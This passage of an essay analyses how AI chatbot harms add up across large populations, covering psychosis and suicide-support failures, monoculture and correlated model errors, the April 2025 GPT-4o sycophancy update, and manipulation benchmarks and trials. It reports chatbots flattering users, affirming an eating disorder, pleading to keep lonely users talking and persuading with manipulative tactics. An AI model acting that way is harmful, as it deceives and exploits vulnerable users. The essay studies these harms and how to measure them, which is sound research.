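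In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the medical records of 215,712 patients receiving mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They found 28 patients (0.013%) whose chatbot use had apparently made psychosis worse. In 18 cases the chatbot seemed to have amplified existing symptoms, and in only 3 did it seem to have set off psychosis in someone who had been healthy. Bergson and colleagues write that their rate converges with OpenAI's, but the comparison is weak because theirs is a share of patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's figures are shares of users and messages in a week. Doctors also record chatbot use only if they find out about it.

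The Astral Codex Ten blog post *In Search Of AI Psychosis* reports a survey of 4,156 readers about whether anyone close to them had shown signs of psychosis linked to AI. From their answers, the author estimated that it affects about 1 in 10,000 people a year. He put the rate at 1 in 100,000 when he counted only people who had no known risk factors and became fully psychotic. As with the chat logs, even these cases could be coincidence, since the lower rate is far below the normal rate of new psychosis. But it leaves out everyone whose existing illness got worse, which is also a harm.

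### More users or a more dangerous product

Total harm can grow while a product gets safer. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) estimated that Americans sought support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. By their estimate, the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them in 2.4 million of the 2024 conversations and 4 million of the 2025 ones. The failure rate fell from 60% to about 33%, but the number of failures rose by 1.6 million.

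The absolute numbers are probably much too high. Mengesha and colleagues took the failure rates from OpenAI's tests with deliberately difficult conversations, and OpenAI warns that error rates in these tests aren't typical of ordinary use. A bad reply also doesn't necessarily injure anyone. But it still matters whether the number of users is growing or the model is getting worse, because the two call for different remedies.

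### Tiny shifts in an average

The argument also applies to effects so small that nobody would notice them in one person. The classic example comes from *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion Through Social Networks* (2014), in which Kramer, Guillory and Hancock experimented on about 689,000 Facebook users. For a week in January 2012, they hid some positive posts from one group's feeds and some negative posts from another's, and hid posts at random from control groups' feeds. A program counted the emotional words in the users' own posts.

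In an experiment on Facebook, users who saw fewer positive posts wrote about one fewer positive word per 1,000. The largest effects were around 0.02 standard deviations, a tenth of the size psychologists usually call small. The researchers argued that, on a network of Facebook's size, even smaller effects than these would have amounted to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. Many people were angrier that Facebook had altered users' feeds without asking than they were about the effect itself. Altering the feeds without consent may have wronged the users whatever the size of the effect.

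The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose argued in *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations* (1985) that many people at low risk can produce more cases of a disease than a few people at high risk. In his figures, mothers under 30 had about half of all babies born with Down's syndrome, while mothers over 40 had 13%, although each older mother faced a much higher risk. Rose concluded that a slight improvement across a whole population, such as lower average blood pressure, can prevent more illness than treating only the people at highest risk. By the same reasoning, a slight change for the worse across a population can make many people ill.

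Suppose low mood follows a bell curve, and serious harm begins 3 standard deviations above the mean. About 0.135% of people are past that point. If a popular product worsens everyone's mood by 0.05 standard deviations, the share rises to 0.159%, or about 240,000 more people per billion. The table shows how much this increase depends on where serious harm begins.

| Harm begins at | Share affected before | Share affected after a shift of 0.05 | Extra people per billion |
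|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 2.28% | 2.56% | 2.8 million |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.135% | 0.159% | 240,000 |
| 4 standard deviations | 0.0032% | 0.0039% | 7,400 |

The calculation assumes that everyone moves by the same amount. If only cheerful people become slightly less cheerful, the average may shift without anyone crossing the line. Or a product might lift some people's mood and lower others', leaving the average unchanged but increasing the spread by 5%. About 790,000 more people per billion would then be past 3 standard deviations, and a study that compared averages would not detect the change.

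The example is also weak because the 240,000 people who cross the line were already within 0.05 standard deviations of it. If the line is just a cut-off on a questionnaire, each of them is barely worse off than before. The number is alarming only if crossing the line brings a new harm, such as a suicide attempt or the loss of a job.

### Small effects and noise

A small measured effect may not be real. The largest effects in the Facebook experiment are unlikely to be due to chance, because with about 155,000 people in each group they were more than five times the standard error. The measurement is more doubtful, because a program that counts words can score "not happy" as positive, and users may have matched the tone of their feeds without feeling any different.

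Most studies are far smaller, and scaling their results up to a billion people scales up the uncertainty too. Suppose a study with 1,000 people in each group finds that a chatbot worsens mood by 0.05 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval runs from an improvement of about 0.04 to a worsening of about 0.14. If harm begins when mood is 3 standard deviations below average, that interval corresponds to anything from about 160,000 fewer people harmed per billion to about 750,000 more. Reporting only the central estimate of 240,000 more would be misleading.

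This is a good reason to demand large randomised studies before announcing a total, but not to assume that the effect is zero, because a study too small to detect a harm can't rule it out.

### Whether trivial burdens can outweigh a grave one

Some philosophers object to adding up harms to different people. Suppose a companion app's pleading messages keep a billion people talking for an extra 80 seconds each, about the largest effect De Freitas and colleagues measured. Together they lose around 2,500 years, or more than thirty lifetimes. Few people would say this is as bad as killing thirty people.

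In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines that Jones is trapped under equipment at a television station and is receiving painful electric shocks. His colleagues can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks they should free him immediately, however many millions are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as his. On this view, we should compare individual complaints and not add up the small ones.

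The objection works well against adding up lost seconds or passing irritation. It doesn't work against rare severe harm, because someone whom a chatbot has talked into a suicide attempt has as strong a complaint as Jones. But philosophers who share Scanlon's approach disagree about whether to assess complaints before or after people are harmed. Before a launch, each user may have only a weak complaint because their chance of disaster is 1 in 100,000, but afterwards thousands of people have a very strong one.

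In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), Johann Frick defends judging such cases by the chances people face beforehand. That seems reasonable for a vaccine that benefits everybody and carries about the same small risk for everyone. The same approach gives less support to launching a chatbot if most of the risk falls on people who are already unwell, because they have a strong complaint even before the launch.

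Derek Parfit's "harmless torturers" example, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), supports taking tiny harms seriously. A thousand torturers each press a button that increases the pain of each of a thousand victims by an amount too small to feel. Once all the torturers have pressed their buttons, every victim is in agony. Parfit concludes that each torturer has acted wrongly, because their acts together cause great suffering.

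Parfit's example doesn't refute Scanlon, because the tiny harms fall on the same people and each victim ends up with a serious complaint. But the example does apply to feeds and chatbots. Ifländer and colleagues cite the case of a teenager who died by suicide after a recommender system showed them more than 20,000 pieces of self-harm content, and argue that no single recommendation did the harm. A company therefore can't defend many small design choices by showing that each makes no noticeable difference.

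Ifländer and colleagues also hold that harms to groups and societies are not simply sums of harms to individuals. If systems constantly misread the emotions of one ethnic group, for example, the injustice may go beyond the members' individual losses. The formula would then leave out part of the harm even with perfect data.

### Benefits and adaptation

Benefits add up just as harms do. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* warns that a minority of users drift towards delusion or suicidal crisis, but accepts that many of the benefits people get from chatbots are real. Mengesha and colleagues say that a full analysis must subtract the harm that AI prevents.

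Suppose a chatbot raises the risk of a crisis by 1 in 1,000 for a million vulnerable users and lowers it by 1 in 100,000 for 499 million others. It causes 1,000 crises and prevents 4,990, so withdrawing it would lead to 3,990 more. But the thousand people it harmed still have grounds to complain if the company could have protected them without taking the benefit from everyone else. OpenAI estimates that an update in 2025 cut unsatisfactory replies in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%, so a safer version was evidently possible. Critics also tend to overlook that a repair to a widely used model reaches all its users at once.

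People often accept small risks for minor benefits. In *Comparing Harms*, Alastair Norcross (1997) points out that someone may reasonably drive to a chemist's for headache tablets despite a minute risk of a fatal crash. The comparison supports accepting some risk from useful products, but it is less convincing when users don't know about the risk or are children.

People may also learn to ignore a chatbot's flattery, much as they learned to ignore junk mail, and the effects of persuasion often fade. If so, the harm measured in someone's first month of use shouldn't be multiplied by their total months of use. But new users keep arriving, including children, and a suicide attempt or the end of a marriage isn't undone when the chatbot's influence fades.

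Anthropic's data so far show no clear sign of adaptation. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with at least moderate potential for disempowerment became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the users, the models or the kinds of conversations users chose to rate had changed. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings fell below average when users seemed to regret what they had done, but stayed high when users had apparently adopted false beliefs.

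## Harms that come from many people using the same system

When many people depend on one system, the harms they suffer are connected, and some critics argue that this connection does harm of its own. Adding up cases separately treats them as unrelated. The clearest example is when the same error affects a person at one company after another.

### The same error everywhere

Suppose five lenders each use a model that wrongly rejects 10% of creditworthy applicants. If the models err independently, the chance that all five reject the same creditworthy applicant is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. If the lenders share one model, the chance is 0.1, because an applicant rejected by one lender is rejected by all of them. The expected number of wrongful rejections per applicant is 0.5 in both cases. The table shows the outcomes for 100,000 creditworthy people who apply to all five lenders.

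| Wrongful rejections per person | People, with five independent models | People, with one shared model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59,049 | 90,000 |
| 1 | 32,805 | 0 |
| 2 | 7,290 | 0 |
| 3 | 810 | 0 |
| 4 | 45 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Total rejections | 50,000 | 50,000 |

The lenders make the same number of mistakes either way, but with a shared model the mistakes all fall on the same people. Almost 31,000 fewer people are wrongly rejected at least once. Sharing a model is worse overall only if the harm to each person grows faster than the number of times they are rejected. With loans it does, because someone rejected by one lender can try another, but someone rejected by all five can't buy the house. Similarly, a customer can avoid one seller's exploitative price by shopping around, unless every seller uses the same pricing software.

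Researchers call this reliance on one algorithm a monoculture, after the farming of a single crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a monoculture can hurt the companies too, even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than the ones it replaces.

In an invented example, two firms each hire one of three candidates, one of whom, Carl, is unsuitable. Each firm's own program ranks Carl first 10% of the time and second 30% of the time. A vendor's better program ranks him first 5% of the time and second 28%. If both firms buy it, one of them hires Carl whenever he isn't ranked last, which is 33% of the time.

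If the firms use their own programs, and these make independent errors, the firm that chooses first hires Carl 10% of the time. Otherwise the second firm chooses between Carl and one other person, and prefers Carl 25% of the time (the 10% when its program ranks him first, plus half of the 30% when it ranks him second). The chance that one of them hires Carl is therefore 10% + 90% × 25%, or 32.5%. Together, the firms do slightly worse with the better program because the second firm has no independent ranking to use. But if each firm is equally likely to choose first, buying the better program lowers a firm's own risk of hiring Carl whatever the other firm does, so both will buy it.

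Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman are more concerned with the applicants. According to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), they argue that shutting the same people out everywhere is unfair to them even if the system is accurate overall. The paper also reports that over 60% of Fortune 100 companies use the same résumé-screening service. Creel has since based the argument on Scanlon's approach to morality, saying that the people shut out can reasonably reject the arrangement if a cheap alternative would exclude fewer people. She suggests that firms randomise some of their decisions.

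Random checks could work in a similar way and let the lenders keep their shared model. If each of the five lenders had someone recheck a random fifth of its rejections, and the rechecks caught every mistake, the share of applicants whom all five wrongly rejected would fall from 10% to 10% × 0.8⁵, or about 3.3%.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposes measuring the problem by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. A result of 1 means no more overlap than chance would produce, and the five lenders with a shared model would score 10,000. In experiments with credit and census data, models trained on the same sample generally failed the same people more often than models trained on separate samples, although their error rates were nearly identical. The overlap was greater for individuals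 than for racial groups, so an audit that only compares groups could miss it.

Sharing a model had less consistent effects than sharing data. Image classifiers built on one large pre-trained model overlapped less in their failures than classifiers trained from scratch.

### When the number of places is fixed

The lending example assumes that a lender can approve everyone who passes. Employers have a limited number of jobs, and *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that this limit defeats the most common objection to monoculture. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten end up without a job whether or not the firms share a ranking. If the firms do share a ranking, the runner-up at the first firm becomes the top remaining candidate at the second, so rejection by one firm doesn't imply rejection by the next.

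This is true of jobs, but not of loans. When all five lenders wrongly reject someone, another applicant doesn't necessarily get a loan as a result. The same is true of insurance, welfare benefits and suspended accounts.

Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that a shared system's mistakes may never be discovered. If the first few recruiters scroll past a good candidate, a hiring platform may stop showing her, and then nobody finds out how good she is. In their simulations, groups that didn't share information were collectively better at finding out which of two options was best.

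*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses simulated hiring to show that whether firms' use of language models harms applicants depends on what is measured. Language models rated real résumés, and each firm interviewed its top quarter. When 20 firms each picked a model at random, around 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had chosen applicants at random. Some of the applicants who got no interviews may have been unsuitable for the job. But when each firm had one job to fill and applicants could choose between offers, successful applicants got jobs they liked more if all the firms used the same model, and sending out many applications gave people less of an advantage.

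### How far language models err together

Using models from different companies could protect people from shared errors if the models made different mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models were more likely to make the same mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

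Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Correlated errors make a second opinion less useful. By a standard formula, N forecasters whose errors have an average correlation of r are equivalent to N / (1 + (N − 1) × r) independent forecasters, or about 1.2 for these three models. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model, which makes ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters.

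Voting among models therefore helps less than one might hope. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the models that got a question wrong usually went wrong in the same way. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) got a modest improvement by choosing models that compose their answers differently. Groups of five such models gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions by majority vote, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups.

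Some of this agreement may only reflect the difficulty of the questions. Suppose two models each get 95% of easy questions right and 55% of hard ones, and half the questions are hard. Each is wrong 25% of the time overall. Even without a shared flaw, both will be wrong on about 10% of questions, rather than the 6% given by multiplying 25% by 25%, because both make most of their errors on the hard questions.

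Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, found that much of the excess agreement between models disappeared once they allowed for how hard each question was, and that some pairs then agreed less than expected. But they had to infer difficulty from how many models failed a question, so they can't tell whether a question was hard or all the models shared a flaw.

An applicant whom every model misjudges loses out whether the models share a flaw or her case is simply hard to judge, so the cause matters more for choosing a remedy than for judging the harm. If the models share a flaw, a lender can help her by using a different kind of model, but if her case is hard, the lender needs better information about her.

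These tests used exam questions, forecasts and résumés, so they don't measure whether different models manipulate the same people. There is some reason to expect that they do, since the 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested affirmed users' actions much more often than people did. Someone who suspects one chatbot of flattery and checks with another may hear the same flattery again.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

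The sycophantic update to GPT-4o exposed a very large number of people to the same fault within two days. Besides the thumbs-up signal, the update included changes meant to make better use of ChatGPT's memory of users and more recent data. According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial on its own, but in some cases the memory feature made the flattery worse.

OpenAI's launch tests did not measure sycophancy, and they had two other weaknesses. The safety tests that could block a release focused mainly on direct harm by malicious users, but sycophancy affected people using the product normally. A small user trial tracked ratings and usage, which flattery tends to increase, and OpenAI gave these favourable results more weight than its expert testers' doubts.

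The events then moved quickly:

- **Thursday 24 April:** OpenAI began the rollout, and finished it the next day.
- **Sunday 27 April:** The company concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, which reduced the problem.
- **Monday 28 April:** It began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

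The episode lasted about five days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. That is an upper limit on the update's reach, and the number of people it harmed is unknown. Many users probably didn't open ChatGPT in those days, or used it only for tasks like coding. But some replies were dangerous. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, citing Bloomberg, describes someone who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about hunger. ChatGPT supplied them, including "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger".

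Most of the harm was probably the sum of the harms to individual users. But relying on the same system also removed a safeguard. If two friends quarrelled that weekend and each asked ChatGPT who was right, it could easily have sided with each of them. If they had asked different people, at least one of them might have heard some criticism.

### Changed norms

Widespread use of chatbots could change social norms, the shared expectations about how people should behave. If most people got used to a confidant that answers at once and always takes their side, a woman who has never used a chatbot might find that her friends resent her for replying the next day or disagreeing with them. This harm is broader than that to a friend who doesn't get an apology because a chatbot took the other person's side, since a changed norm would affect how everyone treats her, not just how one user does.

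For this to happen, users must pick up a habit from machines and carry it over to people, and then enough people must come to expect the new behaviour and enforce it. Some evidence supports the first part. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes an experiment by Shirado and colleagues in which pairs of people remotely drove robotic vehicles and could give way to each other. Automatic steering made the drivers less likely to give way in return, and the effect persisted after the researchers switched the steering off. The experiments on assimilation also found that humanlike AI changes how people see other people, at least for a few minutes.

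The evidence for the second part is much weaker. Gu and colleagues use the term "norm leakage" for habits that people carry over from chatbots to one another, though a habit isn't a norm just because it outlasts a conversation. Yasseri and colleagues point out that their work doesn't establish how long the effect lasts or how far it spreads. Ifländer and colleagues claim that sycophantic systems shift what users expect of other people, but the study they cite measured only people's views of a single conflict straight after a chat.

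Research on human groups shows that a committed minority can change a convention for everyone, so a new norm could spread without everyone using chatbots. But most chatbot users aren't trying to promote a convention. To test the argument, researchers could follow communities that adopt chatbots at different speeds and see whether people who don't use them start to treat one another differently.

### Feedback loops

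The other argument is that models and users reinforce each other. A model influences what people believe, which affects what they write and click, and developers train the next model on the results. The total effect depends on how large each model's shift in opinion is relative to the previous one. Suppose a model shifts its users' average opinion by 1 point, and their writing and ratings lead the next model to shift it by another 0.5 points. If each later model also adds half the previous shift, the total is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, which approaches 2 points. If each added 90% of the previous shift, the total would approach 10 points, and if each added more than 100%, the total would keep growing until something else stopped it.

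There is good evidence that users influence models, since training on their approval can teach a model to flatter. Spiro found signs that models also inherit human errors. Before ChatGPT, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus tended to err on the same topics as the models later did. The correlation was 0.87, but across only five topics.

Evidence for the other half of the loop, in which models influence people, is harder to find. Spiro looked at 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but no more than one would expect if both were moving towards the truth. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an influence as large as the one it estimated, so it can't rule out such an influence. Metaculus forecasters are also much more accurate than the models, and so have little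 reason to copy them.

Because of its timing, the study also provides little evidence about people who have relied on a chatbot for years. Spiro took the first forecast after 1 February 2023, when ChatGPT was about two months old, and compared it with answers from later models such as GPT-4o, which were not yet available.

In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the persuasive effect of AI mostly faded within ten months. That would weaken a feedback loop that runs from one model to the next. A loop within a single long conversation has no months-long gap in which the effect could fade, and the chat logs of delusional users are consistent with such a loop.

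### Whether one system is easier to repair

One defence of shared systems is that a fault in a single system is easier to find and fix. Hedden and Raghavan note that when all firms use one algorithm, an investigator can trace hiring outcomes directly to its ranking. With many algorithms, outcomes also depend on how the algorithms interact and which firm hires first. OpenAI took days to change how ChatGPT treated its users, but nobody could change the behaviour of thousands of human flatterers or swindlers that quickly.

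This advantage depends on someone looking for the right fault. In the experiments by Bommasani and colleagues, accuracy alone didn't reveal which models were failing the same people. A lender that checks only its own error rate would miss the problem too. An auditor would need records that track individuals across companies to find it, and privacy often prevents this. Using different models can also expose mistakes. If four lenders accept someone whom the fifth rejects, the fifth has a reason to check its decision, but lenders that share a model never see such a disagreement.

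The owner must also want to fix the problem. GPT-4o's flattery was obvious and drew complaints within days, so OpenAI had good reason to remove it. A companion app that keeps lonely people talking may be doing what its owner wants, and dependence can take months to show. Central control could then increase the harm, because a company that finds a more effective way to stop people from leaving can send it to every user overnight.

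## How researchers try to measure these harms as risks

Before a company sends an update to every user, it should know how likely the update is to harm people, and how badly. A risk framework is a procedure for finding this out and acting on the answer. It needs a definition of the harmful event, estimates of its likelihood and severity, and a threshold at which the company must act.

Risk is fairly easy to measure for a kettle. The event is the handle breaking and spilling boiling water. The maker can test handles until they break, and hospitals know how bad scalds are. The maker can then refuse to sell any model whose handle breaks more than once in a million uses.

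This is much harder for the fifteen-year-old and her companion app. She might lose ten minutes of sleep to one plea to stay, which no reviewer would call serious, but over 200 school nights that adds up to about 33 hours. It isn't obvious whether the event to measure is the plea, the lost sleep or a dependence that forms over months. Each reply may be acceptable on its own, and Ifländer and colleagues add that people's feelings can still seem like their own after a system has gradually reshaped them. If a researcher asks the girl whether the app is bad for her, she may sincerely say no and be mistaken.

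Researchers therefore measure things that are easier to observe, such as a model's features, its replies or a change in someone's opinion.

### Features that enable manipulation

El-Sayed and colleagues list six mechanisms by which a model can influence people, along with the features that contribute to each. They rank the mechanisms by how likely they are to damage a person's autonomy.

| Risk | Mechanism | Some contributing features |
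|---|---|---|
| Higher | Deception and lack of transparency | Fake expertise, posing as a human |
| Higher | Manipulative strategies | Provoking guilt or fear, gaslighting, threats |
| Intermediate | Trust and rapport | Flattery, claiming to depend on the user emotionally |
| Intermediate | Anthropomorphism | A human name, simulated feelings |
| Intermediate | Altering the choice environment | Default options, leaving out relevant facts |
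| Lower | Personalisation | Remembering the user, adapting to their views |

Personalisation ranks low because it is often harmless. For example, a travel assistant gives a hurried passenger a good reason to take the train by telling her how fast it is. But personalisation can make other tactics more effective, for instance by directing frightening messages at an anxious person.

Designers can use the list to check a product before launch, but one message can fall under several mechanisms. When the companion app says it will be sad without the girl, it claims to depend on her, which is an intermediate risk, and makes her feel guilty, which is a higher one. El-Sayed and colleagues say the ranking is "not an exact science". The ranking also covers only likelihood, so a team would still have to estimate severity.

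They propose several general remedies without matching each one to a feature. Developers can instruct a model to avoid named tactics, ask testers to provoke those tactics, or train a second program to detect them. Instructions are easy to add but unreliable. A plan that addressed each feature separately would be more useful, because the remedies differ. A company might stop an app from claiming to be lonely by changing its instructions, but it may have to limit what the app stores to stop it from exploiting what it remembers.

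### Benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the results. For *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models 660 prompts designed to provoke six kinds of behaviour, and had three other language models judge the replies. The table shows how often each judge found the behaviour, averaged over all 14 models.

| Behaviour | GPT-4o as judge | Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge |
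|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking (changing the meaning of a text while rewording it) | 79% | 66% | 49% |
| User retention (fostering a sense of friendship) | 77% | 73% | 49% |
| Harmful generation | 55% | 50% | 56% |
| Anthropomorphisation (seeming to be a person) | 35% | 40% | 18% |
| Brand bias (favouring the maker's own products) | 29% | 19% | 15% |
| Sycophancy | 13% | 8% | 4% |
| Average | 48% | 43% | 32% |

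Kran and colleagues' headline figure, 48% of cases showing the behaviours, matches GPT-4o's verdicts. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge, the figure would have been 32%. The three judges' rankings of the models were more consistent. All three gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the lowest average and put GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B at or near the top. The benchmark is therefore more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often the behaviours occur. The models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about the chatbots people use in late 2026.

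The prompts also make some of the behaviours hard to avoid. In the user-retention prompts, people ask for friendship or emotional support, so a kind reply to a lonely person could count as a dark pattern.

A person's risk depends on how many replies they receive as well as on the rate of manipulation per reply. If 2% of a chatbot's ordinary replies were manipulative and someone received 50 replies a week, they would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of receiving at least one manipulative reply that week, assuming the replies were independent. *DarkBench* can't give the rate for ordinary replies, because its prompts are deliberately provocative.

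*DarkPatterns-LLM* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can recognise manipulation. Its 401 examples cover seven categories of harm: legal or power-related, psychological, emotional, physical, economic, societal, and harm to autonomy. Six models scored between 71.8 and 89.7 on the main index, compared with 65.2 for a simple classifier that only labelled texts safe or unsafe. On average, the models identified 84% of the physical harms but only 71% of the harms to autonomy, the category closest to manipulation as philosophers define it.

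Each example pairs a harmful response with a safe one, but Asif and colleagues asked the models to classify only the harmful response. A model that called everything unsafe would therefore have raised no false alarms. Models may also recognise guilt-tripping in a response and still use it themselves.

*CogManip* (2026), a benchmark of longer conversations, notes that most safety benchmarks score a single reply. Longer tests can detect tactics that build up over several messages, but tests with simulated users can't measure harms such as lost sleep or drifting away from friends.

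### Whether raters agree

If careful people apply a category to the same replies and reach different verdicts, a company can't base a threshold on it. Simple percentages of agreement are misleading when a harm is rare, because two raters who almost always answer "no" will agree most of the time whatever they think of the difficult cases. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

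The expected disagreement is how often two labels would differ if someone paired all the labels at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff's rule of thumb is to rely on values of at least 0.80 and to draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.80.

Suppose two raters label two sets of 100 replies and disagree about 10 replies in each set. In the first set, both call 45 replies manipulative and 45 harmless. Half of all the labels are then "manipulative", so the disagreement expected by chance is about 50%, and alpha is 1 − 10/50, or 0.80. In the second set, both call 5 replies manipulative and 85 harmless. A tenth of the labels are then "manipulative", so the disagreement expected by chance is about 18%, and alpha is 1 − 10/18, or about 0.45. The raters agree on 90% of the replies in both sets, but in the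 second they agree on only 5 of the 15 replies that either of them calls manipulative.

Abercrombie and colleagues used alpha to improve their taxonomy. Between February and April 2024, volunteers made more than 1,000 annotations of 39 incidents in nine rounds. Software calculated alpha for each incident, and the group used disagreements to find gaps and unclear definitions, then revised the taxonomy. This shows that a large group can refine categories this way. But the description of the rounds gives no alpha values, so it doesn't show whether people can apply "dehumanisation/objectification" consistently. The annotators also belonged to the group that wrote the definitions, so outsiders might agree less.

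Kran and colleagues compared the judge models in *DarkBench* with human annotators using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement. Agreement was highest for harmful generation, the category least related to manipulation, with a kappa of at least 0.90. Kappa was between 0.42 and 0.56 for sneaking, and ranged from 0.27 to 0.73 for sycophancy, depending on the judge.

Agreement between raters can be low even when a definition is well written. Two people may understand exactly what Janice's father did to stop her going to New York and still disagree about whether it was manipulation. High agreement doesn't prove that the raters are right either, since language models often make the same mistakes and two of them could agree on a wrong verdict.

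### Trials with human participants

Researchers need human participants to find out whether manipulation works. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments that Google DeepMind ran on its Gemini 3 Pro model. The 10,101 participants lived in the United States, Britain and India, and considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement.

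Participants rated their view from 0 to 100. A third of them then read cards that favoured one side, and the rest exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model, which had a hidden goal of persuading them. For half of this second group, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics. For the other half, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone. Afterwards, participants rated their view again and decided whether to give up or stake a small bonus in line with that view.

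The table compares both versions of the model with the cards. An odds ratio of 2 means the odds of an outcome were twice as high among people who talked to the model as among people who read the cards. For instance, 31% of card readers switched sides on a policy, compared with 46% of those who talked to the version given only a goal, which gives an odds ratio of 1.83.

| Topic | Switched sides: told to manipulate | Switched sides: goal only | Committed money: told to manipulate | Committed money: goal only |
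|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 2.10 | 1.83 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Finance | 3.44 | 3.05 | 1.52 | 1.38 |
| Health | 1.42 | 0.79 | 1.16 | 1.02 |

All the finance results were statistically significant, but neither version had a significant effect on money on the other two topics. Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two, so a company that tested only American investors could badly misjudge the risk elsewhere.

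Using more manipulative tactics did not reliably make the model more persuasive. In the policy experiments, 30.3% of its replies contained a manipulative tactic when the researchers told it to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when they gave it only a goal. The two versions didn't differ significantly on any of the four outcomes, which included strengthening an existing view and signing a petition. Across all three topics, the version told to manipulate did significantly better in 3 of 12 comparisons.

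Participants were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it disparaged a group or cast doubt on other sources of information. The model may have appealed to fear or guilt when someone was already resisting, so these correlations don't establish that such appeals backfire.

Another language model counted the tactics. Measured against ordinary people's labels, it was 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on a set of difficult ones. When experts labelled a small sample of the difficult examples, agreement (alpha) was 0.15 between the experts and the model and −0.05 between the experts and the ordinary people. Low agreement was to be expected because the difficult set left out obvious negatives, but these figures suggest that nobody can yet count subtle tactics precisely.

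The trials are good evidence that counting manipulative tactics can't replace measuring effects. But the trials can't show how much harm manipulation does, because people may also have changed their minds for good reasons, and researchers can't ethically cause serious harm to see how often it happens. An attempt to manipulate someone can wrong them even if it fails, so the weak link between tactics and persuasion doesn't make the tactics acceptable.

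### Testing relationships over time

Some researchers are making the tests longer. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), participants plan a trip or research a work presentation in a conversation of 13 or 15 turns with an assistant. At five fixed points the assistant tries to steer them, and each attempt leads to a decision. Researchers can therefore measure what participants do after each tactic, but still only within a single sitting.

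In *Why human–AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025), Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues argued that developers should also consider how a system and its user change each other over a long relationship. The user's preferences may shift, so giving them what they want in the moment can conflict with their long-term well-being, and a satisfaction score at the end of each chat would not detect that conflict.

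A better test would randomly assign new adult users of a companion app to a version that pleads when they leave or one that says goodnight. Researchers would record sleep, loneliness and time with friends at the start, after a month and after six months. They would also need to question the friends, who can be harmed without using the app. They would need to keep tracking people who stop using the app, because if the unhappiest users drop out of the study when they quit, the pleading version will look safer than it is.

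### Methods from safety engineering

Engineers have long had to anticipate accidents before anyone is hurt. In one common method, failure mode and effects analysis, a team lists the ways each part of a product could fail. They score each possible failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three scores to decide what to fix first.

A team might score the companion app's pleading 4 for severity, 8 for frequency and 9 for difficulty of detection, which multiply to 288. A payment page that crashes might score 3, 5 and 1, which multiply to 15. Scoring detection separately is useful because victims may not notice the harm. But the scores are only ranks, and multiplying them can mislead. A severe failure scored 8, 2 and 4 gets the same result, 64, as a moderate one scored 4, 4 and 4.

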